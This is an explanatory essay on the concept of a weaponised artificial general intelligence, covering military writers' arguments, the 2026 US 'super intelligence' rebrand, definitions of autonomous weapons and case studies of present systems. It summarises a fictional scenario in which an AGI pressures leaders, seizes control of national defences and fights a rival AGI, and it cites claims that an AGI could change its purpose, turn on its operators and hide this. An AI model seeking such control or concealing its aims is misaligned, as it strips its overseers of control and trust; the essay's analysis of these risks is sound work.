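# Weaponised artificial general intelligence: the concept, its plausibility and the claim of superhuman capability

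## The idea of a weaponised general intelligence

A weaponised artificial general intelligence is a hypothetical military system that could take on any task that arises in war. Armed forces already own weapons that act without an operator, but people fix each weapon's task in advance. A missile-defence battery, for example, can only shoot at incoming missiles. The hypothetical system could steer a swarm of drones, redraw a supply plan or work out a new kind of radar, and it could take up jobs that nobody had in mind when building it. Some writers also make the much stronger claim that such a system would greatly exceed people in every ability.

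The idea grew out of AI research and philosophy, and military writers in the United States and China have since taken it up. Their essays mix several claims that can each be true or false independently. For instance, a system might be general without being superhuman, or it might be superhuman and still not follow orders. The first step in separating these claims is to define four terms.

### From narrow AI to superintelligence

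Narrow AI can do only the tasks its makers built or trained it for, though it can outperform every human at them. The military theorist Zweibelson (2023), in *PART II: Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, gives the example of Watson, the IBM program that defeated the best players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Such programs are fragile because their skill does not carry over when the rules of the game change.

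A general-purpose model is a trained AI model that can handle many kinds of task without being rebuilt for each one. For example, the large language model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT can summarise reports, write computer code and translate letters. Such models fit badly into the older division between narrow and general AI, because they can attempt a wide range of tasks but are not equally good at all of them.

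Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches or surpasses people across most or all cognitive tasks, including tasks its builders never prepared it for. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In war, an AGI no better than a competent staff officer would still be valuable, mostly because an army could run thousands of copies of it around the clock. A superintelligence could find plans and inventions that no number of competent officers would find.

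Writers do not keep to these meanings. Zweibelson's later article, *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats AGI and superintelligence as two names for an intellect that greatly exceeds people in every useful domain. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong and Hu, 2025) is an essay by two military academics in *PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the Chinese armed forces. The editor's introduction describes AGI as intelligence on a par with that of humans. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed in the US Congress by Sanders and Casar, would outlaw "artificial superintelligence", but under its definition a system need only match people across a broad range of tasks, which is roughly what most other writers mean by AGI. Two authors who seem to disagree about whether AGI would transform war may therefore be thinking of machines with different levels of capability.

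### What the military writers claim

Zweibelson's 2023 article contrasts today's cruise missile, which cannot suddenly decide to study poetry or join an antiwar protest, with the AI systems of later decades, which would not have those limits. The contrast rests on the historical claim that the stirrup, the firearm and the atomic bomb each changed how people fought, but people still made every decision. A general AI would be the first instrument of war able to think about war for itself, perhaps in terms that no human would recognise.

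Zweibelson describes this as a change in a person's place in the "loop" of decisions that leads to an attack. A person in the loop approves each significant action. A person on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself and steps in when something unusual happens, as when an automatic rocket defence detects what might be an aircraft. With faster weapons, the operator ends up behind the loop, learning of decisions after the machine has made them. Finally, people are under the loop, subject to a single superintelligent system that makes all the important decisions for human civilisation.

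The missile in the example lacks both the ability to study poetry and the freedom to choose poetry over its target. A machine could have the ability without the freedom, as when a present chatbot discusses a sonnet because a user asked it to. Generality requires only the ability. The freedom, which the antiwar protest illustrates, bears on whether a general system would obey. An army that wanted an AGI would want it to have a great deal of the ability and very little of the freedom, and whether such a system is possible is one of the hardest questions in the subject.

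Zweibelson called the 2023 article a "thought piece" and wrote that general AI was decades away, if anyone could build it at all, and that a war fought with lesser AI might wreck civilisation first. The 2026 article drops the caution about dates and predicts an AI that exceeds human cognitive ability within a decade. It calls AGI "the ultimate asymmetric weapon", meaning one to which an opponent without it has no answer.

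The argument behind that phrase starts with an AI system that could write a doctoral dissertation as good as a human student's in a month instead of several years. Its owner could make a thousand copies and have a thousand dissertations in the same month, some of them on how to improve the system. Zweibelson then imagines a million dissertations produced in a week, then a day, then an hour, and asks what a government could do with that knowledge. The answer is another thought experiment, in which the Germany of 1938 gains a century of technical progress and invades Poland with stealth bombers and turbine-powered tanks. Neither thought experiment is evidence that this will happen. The first assumes that written research turns into better AI without a slower stage delaying it, and the second assumes that new knowledge becomes working equipment in the hands of trained crews.

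Zweibelson compares AGI with nuclear weapons. Unlike a nuclear bomb, which does only what its designers made it to do, an AGI could change its own purpose, turn on its operators and hide the change from them. Fear of AGI could also make nuclear war more likely. If the first country to reach AGI gains a lead that no arsenal can deter, a rival's last chance to act comes just before that moment, and Zweibelson thinks some governments might consider a nuclear first strike then. This danger could arise even if nobody ever managed to build an AGI, because leaders would only have to believe that a rival was about to.

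The article opens with a short story that illustrates the idea. OpenAI announces a preliminary AGI in late 2026. In 2027 China follows through theft and reverse-engineering, and the US government takes control of the American systems. By 2030 the American AGI has invented defences that make incoming missiles harmless, and it presses the country's leaders for access to every defence system, arguing that only an AGI can stop the Chinese one. It takes control on 27 May 2030. Within twelve hours the Chinese AGI puts the threat at nearly 100 per cent and responds. The two systems destroy each other in a fight that nobody sees, almost all advanced technology stops working, and humanity is back at a seventeenth-century level, unsure which side won. Both societies collapse even though the machines never directly break a rule, adopted by policymakers early in the story, that no AGI may harm a human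 being.

Zweibelson calls this kind of conflict "phantasmal war". Its target is a society's shared sense of what is real. An AGI might carry out untraceable cyberattacks, bring down financial markets and flood the news with forged video, all at once, until people could no longer tell whether they were at war or whether they had lost. The account is hard to test because, by definition, the victims would not notice the war.

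Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng wrote their essay for *PLA Daily* in January 2025, between Zweibelson's two articles. They start from the doubt, which they say many people share, that large AI models will do more than make existing weapons smarter and more efficient. Zweibelson disputes a similar doubt in 2026 and attributes it to the "boomers", a nickname for people who expect AI to remain a useful tool under human control. Cyberweapons are a reason for caution, because many countries placed high hopes in them at first, and in retrospect those hopes look exaggerated. Rong and Hu answer that AGI is different in kind because it would react quickly, have broad knowledge and, above all, accelerate science and technology, which would keep producing new military means.

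Most of the essay then consists of questions, with answers more cautious than the opening. One is whether AGI would end war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, and a machine that judged better might prevent some of them. But Rong and Hu expect AGI to create new uncertainty, an "artificial intelligence fog", and to make leaders overconfident. They also think it would favour the attacker, making a first strike the best defence.

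Rong and Hu see a dilemma in using AGI for deterrence. An AGI deters the enemy much less if human commanders keep the authority to fire, but if they hand it over, machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. Rong and Hu conclude that AI must remain under human control, though they ask whether people could control something more intelligent than themselves. They also think AGI's abilities would be limited, because the study of war is practical as well as theoretical and AGI cannot grasp the practical side.

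Hu's career gives the essay some weight. He held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system, and both authors belong to its National Defense University. The essay's English translator concludes that such a man writing about AGI "is not futurism". However, the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, the ordinary commercial kind. The translator points out that Rong and Hu spell the term out once and then use the English letters "AGI" throughout, which suggests that they mean the transformative kind. But they once call large language models a representative form of AGI, so they may also have the commercial kind in mind.

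All three texts are speculative, and none reports a trial of a general military system or a programme to build one. They do show that people inside military institutions take the possibility seriously enough to publish on it, under the imprint of the US Marine Corps University and in a newspaper whose editors check articles against the Communist Party's positions, but this is far from adopting it as policy. According to the translator, Chinese military writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters such as procurement and the use of existing models, and the essay had no visible successor.

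### Three roles under one name

In these texts, "weaponised AGI" covers at least three roles, although the term suggests a single object, like a bomb. The American system in Zweibelson's story fills more than one of these roles, and Zweibelson does not note when it shifts between them.

As a controller of weapons, the AGI flies the aircraft, steers the drones or fires the interceptors. Rong and Hu describe autonomous weapons of this kind, which AGI makes fast, numerous and hard to defend against. The AGI must act quickly and reliably while an enemy jams signals and lays decoys. This role may require little generality, since a system that only intercepts missiles does not need to know law or chemistry.

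As a planner and commander, the AGI decides what the weapons are for. It analyses intelligence, estimates the enemy's intentions and chooses where to attack, and people or simpler machines carry out the orders. Zweibelson imagines ten thousand digital successors to Clausewitz and other theorists of war, working out a strategy in milliseconds. Generality matters far more in this role, because a campaign involves supply, politics, weather and morale together. Practical judgement, which Rong and Hu argue AGI lacks, also matters far more.

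An AGI that invents weapons could work for years in a laboratory, away from any battlefield, and produce what might be a conventional missile with a fixed task. The American system in the story is an inventor when it devises the missile defences and a controller when it takes over the country's forces. The 1938 thought experiment involves only invention, because German officers command and German crews drive the tanks.

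Designing weapons, planning campaigns and controlling weapons are separate jobs, and evidence that a machine can do one may not show that it can do another. A drone that outflies human pilots is little evidence that a machine could plan a campaign, and a model that proves theorems is better evidence that machines can invent than that they can command. The risks also differ. Engineers can test a new design for months before anyone depends on it, and can discard it, but a commander who has given a machine control of missiles may discover its mistake only when the missiles land. Phantasmal war combines planning and control, but uses forged video and computer intrusions instead of explosives.

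### "Super intelligence" as an official word

In autumn 2026 the vocabulary became even more confusing, because the US government adopted "super intelligence" as its word for AI in general. President Trump had proposed the name at the United Nations in September, complaining that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his social media followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that "super intelligence" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. Trump signed an executive order to replace the old term on 29 September (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

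The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, the official in charge, described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). To readers who have the older meaning of superintelligence in mind, this sounds like an announcement that the hypothetical weapon now exists.

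The order defines super intelligence the way US law already defined artificial intelligence. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, quotes the definition as a machine-based system that can, for objectives people have set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. The definition sets no level of ability, so a spam filter or a program that recommends films satisfies it. In *AI by any other name?*, the lawyer Dickey writes that the immediate change is linguistic, and that the practical problem is managing two vocabularies that may describe the same systems.

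The Pentagon's equipment did not change either. Existing programmes and contracts continued under the new name, including the Maven Smart System, a software platform that Palantir built to help commanders combine intelligence and direct forces. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) states that the new terminology marks no technological milestone, and that outside government "superintelligence" usually refers to hypothetical systems beyond human-level general intelligence. Some of the experts in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) call the word more aspirational than accurate. Officials do not yet use it consistently, and *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that departments used both the old and new terms on the same web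 page.

The White House defended the new name by arguing that today's most advanced systems far exceed what people imagined when the phrase "artificial intelligence" first came into use. This may well be true, but the order applies the name to weak and strong systems alike, so the name doesn't show how capable a system is. The renaming is also no evidence against the existence of very capable machines, since only their performance can settle that question. In American military documents from late 2026 onwards, a phrase such as "SI-First" means roughly "AI first".

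### The argument in five premises

With the roles and the labels out of the way, the case for weaponised AGI as a supreme weapon comes down to five premises:

1. People can build an artificial general intelligence.
2. Such a system can exceed people in every dimension of ability.
3. Armed forces would make a weapon of it.
4. Its greater intelligence would give its owner military superiority.
5. It would obey its owner.

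The conclusion is that whoever builds the system first holds a weapon that no rival without one can resist. No single author sets out the argument in this form, but each premise is relied on or disputed in the texts above.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so it is less secure than any one of them. If a reader gives each premise, for illustration, an 80 per cent chance of being true assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵), so the reader can find every premise likely and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

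Weaker conclusions require fewer assumptions. To conclude that some armed force will one day use an AGI in war, we need to assume only that people can build one and that soldiers would want it. The machine would not have to be superhuman, let alone superhuman in everything. A country might even gain military superiority from a system with obvious weaknesses, if the system was strong in the things that decide wars.

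Rong and Hu expect AGI to disrupt war more than mechanisation did, but they reject the claim that it would be superior in every dimension. They hold that AGI cannot master war as a practical matter and that no AI technology could easily replicate human nature. Zweibelson, in 2026, accepts nearly all of the argument but denies that the system would obey its owners. A system that surpassed its owners in every respect and did not obey them would not be their weapon, and it would endanger the country that won the race to build it along with everyone else. Zweibelson still urges the "Free World" to win that race, arguing that a hostile government would otherwise get there first.

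The premises also affect one another. Generals who doubted that an AGI would follow orders would have a strong reason to keep it away from weapons, unless they feared a rival's AGI more than their own. How reliably an AGI must obey also depends on its job. If it only invented things, its owners could inspect each design and decline to build it, so they could benefit from a system they only half trusted. They would have no such chance with an AGI that already controlled their missiles.

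## What present autonomous weapons can and cannot decide

The US Navy first deployed the Phalanx, a gun that can decide when to fire, at sea in 1980. Many later weapons can also fly, search and manoeuvre without an operator, but neither they nor the Phalanx can do a job they were not designed for.

Task-bound autonomy is the freedom to act without an operator, but only within a task, a target type and an area that people set beforehand. Hardware and programming mostly determine the task, so a gun programmed to track missiles has no software for anything else. People define the target type by features that sensors can measure, such as a range of speeds, a radar frequency or the outline of a tank. The limit on the area may be a boundary on a digital map or the distance the weapon can fly on its fuel.

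The target type causes the most trouble, because a description that sensors can match never captures everything a commander intends. A commander who wants to destroy enemy radars does not want to destroy a decoy, or a radar that the enemy has parked beside a hospital, but the weapon attacks whatever fits the description.

A buyer or a lawyer therefore learns very little from the word "autonomous" on its own. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* recommends specifying which functions of a system are autonomous, within what limits, and how its users will enforce those limits.

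### The American and United Nations definitions

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages, or attacks, only targets that a human operator has selected, as when a pilot locks a missile onto a particular aircraft and the missile steers itself there.

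This definition depends on whether the weapon or a person selects the target. It sets no minimum level of intelligence, so even a crude machine can qualify. A weapon is still autonomous if an operator watches it and can stop it, as long as it doesn't need the operator's approval to fire. An AGI that planned campaigns or invented missiles would not be an autonomous weapon in this sense unless someone also connected it to weapons and let it select targets.

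The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, although people often think it does. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision, corrects both mistakes and notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons. Supervised weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt from that approval. Cyberweapons are also exempt, so an AGI that fought only through computer intrusions, as in part of Zweibelson's phantasmal war, would fall outside the best-known American rule on autonomous weapons.

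The 2023 text also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. This assumes that the weapon can detect when it has reached the limits of its task. A clock can show that time has run out, and a satellite receiver can show that the weapon has left its area, but no such instrument can detect when a target fits the description and is still the wrong thing to attack.

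On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and by early December there was no public sign of a revised text, so the 2023 wording is still the one to use. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, argues for tightening the definitions rather than starting again. It says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons, lethal autonomous weapons and the newer idea of "agentic warfare".

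No international definition has the force of law. Since 2017 a group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The group's draft text of 2024 and 2025 gives a working definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target, and attack it, without a person intervening in those steps. This is close to the American definition, and neither requires a particular level of intelligence.

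In November 2026 the 128 parties to the convention met in Geneva for a review conference, where most of them hoped to start negotiating a binding treaty. More than 100 states wanted new law, and seven of them, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, pushed for a treaty within a year. The convention works by consensus, so a few states could block the rest. The talks broke down early on 21 November after an all-night session, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*'s reporting. It blames Russia, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames the United States as well.

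The conference only asked states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and did not decide whether it would be binding. The working definition therefore remains a drafting tool, and governments can keep using their own definitions.

### Three dimensions of autonomy

Some of the confusion arises because "autonomy" can refer to several properties that vary independently. The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz separated three of them in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2015).

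One dimension is the human's relation to the machine. A person can be in the loop or on the loop, positions that Zweibelson also describes, or out of the loop and unable to intervene once the machine has started.

Another dimension is the machine's complexity. The simplest devices respond to a single trigger, such as a tripwire. More complex machines follow long sets of rules, and the most complex choose how to reach a goal, so even their engineers may be unable to predict each action. Scharre and Horowitz note that writers often reserve the word "autonomous" for the most complex machines, though no clear line separates these from the rest.

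The remaining dimension is the kind of decision that the machine takes over. Scharre and Horowitz compare a toaster with a landmine. Both are simple and work without a person once someone has set them, but a mistake by the landmine can kill someone, while a mistake by the toaster only burns a slice of bread. Because autonomy applies to particular decisions, it makes little sense to call a whole weapon autonomous. An aircraft may navigate by itself while its pilot picks every target, and a missile may pick its target but depend on a crew to choose the launch time.

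None of these three dimensions measures generality, the breadth of tasks that a system can do competently. A mine operates outside human control but has no generality, and a very complex machine may still do only one thing. An engineer can describe a present weapon fully by listing the decisions it takes (where to fly, what to track, when to fire) and rating each one on all three dimensions. Nobody could finish such a list for a weaponised AGI, because the system could take on decisions that its builders had not thought of.

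### Four systems and the edges of their tasks

The **Phalanx** is a ship's last defence against incoming missiles. It combines a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun with a search radar, a tracking radar and a computer. The crew decides beforehand whether to switch it on, in which directions it may fire, and whether it needs permission for each engagement. Engineers have already set the criteria it uses to identify a threat.

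In automatic mode, the gun's search radar picks up an object, and the computer works out whether it is approaching, whether its speed lies within set limits and whether it could still turn and hit the ship. If the object meets these criteria, the gun aims and fires. The radar then follows the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim until they meet. All this takes seconds, too little time for a sailor to check each step. On the three scales, the human is on the loop, the machine is moderately complex, and the decision is lethal but very narrow.

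Two accidents show the limits of the criteria. In a 1989 exercise, the Phalanx on USS *El Paso* shot down a target drone, then fired again at the falling wreck, which still met its criteria for a threat. Some of the bullets hit another American ship, USS *Iwo Jima*, and killed an officer. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar, to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri*. In both cases, a sailor who could see the scene would have known that there was nothing to shoot at or that a friendly ship was in the way, but the gun had no way to represent either fact.

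The Harpy is an Israeli drone that hunts radars and destroys itself in the attack. Its crew loads descriptions of the radar signals to look for, chooses a search area and launches it. The crew does not need to know whether there is a radar in the area, or where. The drone circles for up to a few hours, compares the signals it receives with the loaded descriptions, picks a match and dives into the source.

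This makes the Harpy a clearer example of an autonomous weapon than most missiles that home in on radar. The pilot who fires such a missile usually knows of a particular radar, and the missile is in the air for only a few minutes. With the Harpy, people choose the kind of target and the region, and the machine selects the individual target with no human in the loop. It does this with fairly simple technology that dates from the 1980s.

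A commander might launch a Harpy drone at an enemy radar so that bombers can cross a valley that night. If the radar crew learns that drones are overhead and switches the radar off, the bombers can pass and the attack has served its purpose, but the Harpy keeps circling. If the radar comes back on at dawn, when the bombers are home and a ceasefire has begun, a Harpy that still has fuel will attack it. The drone would be working as designed, because its task was to hit a radar, and that task did not depend on the bombers or the ceasefire.

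The X-62A is an F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that different computer programs can fly it. Between December 2022 and September 2023, it made 21 test flights under AI control for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023, it flew mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. The AI programs had learned to fly mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a program practises in a simulator and keeps the behaviour that earns the most reward.

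People chose the opponent, the airspace, the start of each fight, the safety rules and what counted as winning. The AI handled the stick and throttle from moment to moment, and it could find manoeuvres that nobody had taught it. It is by far the most complex of these machines, but it made no decision to kill, since the fights were exercises, and it could not have switched to another task, such as escorting a transport plane or photographing a bridge.

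Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, ready to switch the AI off, though DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. Engineers on the ground did most of the adapting to new situations. They changed the software between flights when the aircraft behaved in ways they did not want, altering more than 100,000 lines over the programme.

Newer uncrewed combat aircraft follow the same division of labour. Anduril, an American arms company, first flew its YFQ-44A in October 2025. People made the mission plan, but the company stressed that nobody steered the aircraft by remote control and that it followed the plan, managed its own throttle and came back to land at the push of a button.

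**Drone swarms** divide a task among several machines. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described a Ukrainian attack with three drones running software from the company Swarmer. People chose the target area and gave permission to strike. The drones divided the work and decided exactly when to attack and which would go first. If one ran low on battery, another could take its place. Three people could run the operation, instead of the nine that three drones would otherwise have needed.

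Responding to a failing battery is part of the swarm's task because programmers foresaw the problem and wrote a response. If the soldiers in the target area raised a white flag, the software would need a way to recognise surrender and treat it as important. Public descriptions of the system mention neither ability, so the people watching would have to decide whether to call off the attack. They may be unable to reach the drones if the enemy is jamming radio signals, which is also when an army most wants its drones to act alone.

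The four systems therefore adjust only to changes that their designers foresaw. After any other change, they either carry on as though nothing had happened or leave the problem to a person. None of them can work out what its commander would want in a situation that nobody described to it.

### Two definitions with a much higher bar

Some governments have reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that could understand a commander's intent. Joint Doctrine Note 2/11 (2011), the British Ministry of Defence's guide to uncrewed aircraft, defines an autonomous system as one that "is capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose suitable actions to achieve the result its commander wants. Such a system would need the same understanding of its situation as a human, according to the note. A machine that only follows rules is classed as "automated", however elaborate the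 rules are.

By the British standard, the Phalanx, the Harpy, the X-62A and the swarm are all automated. A Harpy that met the standard would recognise that the bombers had already got through while the radar was silent, and would request new orders or return. Doing this reliably, for any aim a commander might have, would require extensive knowledge of war, politics and people. The British standard therefore comes close to requiring general intelligence, at least for a system with broad duties. A machine could conceivably understand intent within one small field and nothing beyond it.

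China's position paper for the UN talks in April 2018 set a different high bar. It listed five characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

1. The weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
5. It evolves, learning from its surroundings and expanding its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations".

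The item on evolution comes closer to generality than anything else in these definitions. A Harpy that taught itself to jam radios or plan a landing would gain a new function, whereas a program that surprises its makers with a new dogfighting manoeuvre only exceeds their expectations. The weapons described above gain new functions only when engineers update them.

The table applies the four definitions to the same systems and to a hypothetical AGI that controls missiles and always obeys an order to stop.

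| System | United States, 2023 | UN working text | Britain, 2011 | China, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated | Outside: crew can stop it |
| Harpy | Autonomous | Autonomous | Automated | Outside: does not evolve |
| X-62A in the 2023 tests | Outside: fired no weapons | Outside: fired no weapons | Automated | Outside: pilots could stop it |
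| Swarm, with people choosing the target | Semi-autonomous | Outside, if people select each target | Automated | Outside: does not evolve |
| Obedient AGI controlling missiles | Autonomous, if it picks targets | Autonomous, if it picks targets | Autonomous | Outside: people can stop it |

Critics object that the British and Chinese definitions exclude every existing weapon, so a government can promise never to build autonomous weapons while it buys machines that select and attack targets by themselves. Britain has told the UN talks that it neither has nor intends to develop fully autonomous weapons, though the Royal Navy uses the Phalanx. In 2018 a House of Lords committee on AI said the British definition was out of step with those of most other governments and asked the ministry to change it, but the ministry declined. By December 2023 the government had no working definition, and a second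 Lords committee, which had examined AI weapons, asked it to adopt one.

The objection is even stronger against the Chinese list, which covers only weapons that meet all five of its conditions. An army has little use for a weapon that it cannot stop and that kills regardless of target, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate weapons. A treaty based on the list would ban only such weapons and permit all others, including the obedient AGI in the table, however far its abilities exceeded those of people.

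The high bar has a reasonable defence. If selecting a target is enough to make a machine autonomous, the word covers defensive guns that navies have used for more than forty years and that few governments want to give up. Calling a Harpy autonomous also implies that it makes decisions as an officer does, when it only matches signals to a list. The British note reserves the word for machines that would exercise judgement, which makes clear that the people who wrote and applied the rules remain responsible for a rule-following weapon. China's defenders can add that a narrow ban is better than none. In 2022 China proposed banning weapons with the five characteristics as "unacceptable" and regulating the others, which would at least bring present weapons under some rules.

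The reply is sound as a point about terminology, but not as a basis for regulation. Machines that do not meet the British definition caused the recorded deaths, and a machine can kill people by wrongly matching a signal to a list, without understanding anything. The American and UN definitions are more useful for regulating present weapons because they identify the decision that leads to a death. They are unsuitable for the question of weaponised AGI, because a forty-year-old gun and a machine able to do a general's job would both meet them. The British definition distinguishes those two better, and machines may come to meet it, now that language models can turn a commander's stated aim into a draft plan.

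### What the Pentagon plans to field

In a speech to junior officers and sergeants on 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced two projects whose names might suggest a move towards more general weapons.

Project Meridian is a study of future warfare directed by Elon Musk, the arms entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich. They must identify the weapons troops will need, propose ways to develop them and deliver their findings by 28 January 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reports that Pete Hegseth's memo expects war to change through AI, robots, autonomous machines, biotechnology and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. Meridian might therefore recommend work on general systems, but it will not field anything itself. Critics have questioned its independence. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, points out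 that it puts defence contractors in charge of planning what the military will need.

The Autonomous Warfare Command will bring the armed forces' scattered drone efforts under a commander of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. Officials want it to begin work by 1 October 2027, and a memo of 30 November 2026 sets a 7 January deadline for sending the president a nominee to lead it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress must authorise a new command of this kind.

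According to the memo, the command's mission is to build and sustain "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. In the speech, Hegseth compared expensive weapons such as cruise missiles to lightning and asked for "steady wind and rain" as well, meaning masses of drones cheap enough to lose. The command builds on a programme that has already sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East, as *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) reports. The Pentagon office preparing the command manages underwater and ground vehicles, defences against drones, and swarming software, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*.

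As described, these systems perform only set tasks. The command is meant to field far more such machines and update them faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth drew the same lesson from Ukraine, where in his view no single type of drone wins wars and a system's ability to adapt matters most. Under his plan, soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs would adapt the machines, much as DARPA's engineers did between flights of the X-62A. That could give the armed forces as a whole some of the flexibility that each drone lacks, but only as fast as people can rewrite software.

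Speed also creates risks. Hegseth suggested testing weapons on the battlefield whenever feasible, and Turse quotes a budget analyst, Gabe Murphy, who fears that the command will cut out the oversight that autonomous systems need. For task-bound weapons this is a practical worry, because engineers rely on testing to find cases such as the falling drone and the cloud of chaff before anybody is in the line of fire.

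Software for running battles fits the pattern less well. The Pentagon's AI strategy, announced earlier in 2026, includes "battle management agents" alongside AI-powered swarms, according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department's AI Acceleration Strategy*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* treats the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The software that assigns tasks in such a chain might have a much wider task than the drones, even if each drone's task is fixed.

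## Generality: a military system not tied to set tasks

Software that runs a whole battle has a wider job than any drone it directs, but it may still be useless for anything else. A weaponised AGI would need enough generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do competently, to take on tasks its builders never considered. The weapons described so far have almost no generality.

Early thinking about AGI included military work. According to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, Mark Gubrud defined the term in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He described systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. This includes military supply and legal work as well as combat.

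### Breadth, skill and freedom to act

A Phalanx gun hits incoming missiles far more reliably than any sailor could, but it can do nothing else. A new recruit is less skilled at that task but has much more generality, because a recruit can drive a truck, cook, carry a stretcher and fill in a form, even if rather badly in most cases.

Generality depends partly on capability, because a task counts towards generality only if the system does it competently, and someone has to decide what competent means. METR uses a high standard, reserving "AGI" for systems that could do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including projects that last months. By a lower standard, such as the work of an average clerk, the same system would count as more general.

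Autonomy is separate from both. A chatbot that can discuss supply, law and ballistics is broad but may do nothing until somebody types a question, while a Harpy drone acts for hours without an operator but looks only for radars. The table gives an example of each combination.

| | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A program that marks tanks in satellite photographs for an analyst to check | The Harpy, which finds and attacks radars by itself |
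| **General** | A language model that answers a staff officer's questions on any subject | The hypothetical weaponised AGI, which receives a war aim and pursues it |

Both scales are in fact gradual. The table also leaves out skill, and a general and highly autonomous system might be mediocre at everything it did.

Moving a system from left to right in this table is much easier than moving it from top to bottom. An army can make a system more autonomous by removing the step at which an officer approves its output, which may take an afternoon of programming. Changing a Harpy's permissions will not enable it to plan a supply route. Although Harpies look more like the hypothetical weapon, an army that owns a general system with low autonomy is therefore closer to having that weapon than an army with thousands of Harpies.

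### Measuring generality

The most ambitious attempt to put a number on breadth comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning the system under test.
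- **μ** (mu) is an environment, which could be a game, a maze or a battle. It sends the agent observations and rewards, and the agent responds with actions.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
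- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity, so simple environments count most.
- **Υ** (upsilon) is the agent's score, the weighted sum of its rewards.

Suppose each environment takes 10 bits to describe and so has a weight of 1/1,024. A specialist that earns 0.9 in one environment and nothing elsewhere scores about 0.0009. A mediocre generalist that earns 0.3 in a hundred environments scores about 0.029, more than thirty times as much. The formula heavily favours breadth, but an agent could get the same score by doing many things passably or a few simple things very well.

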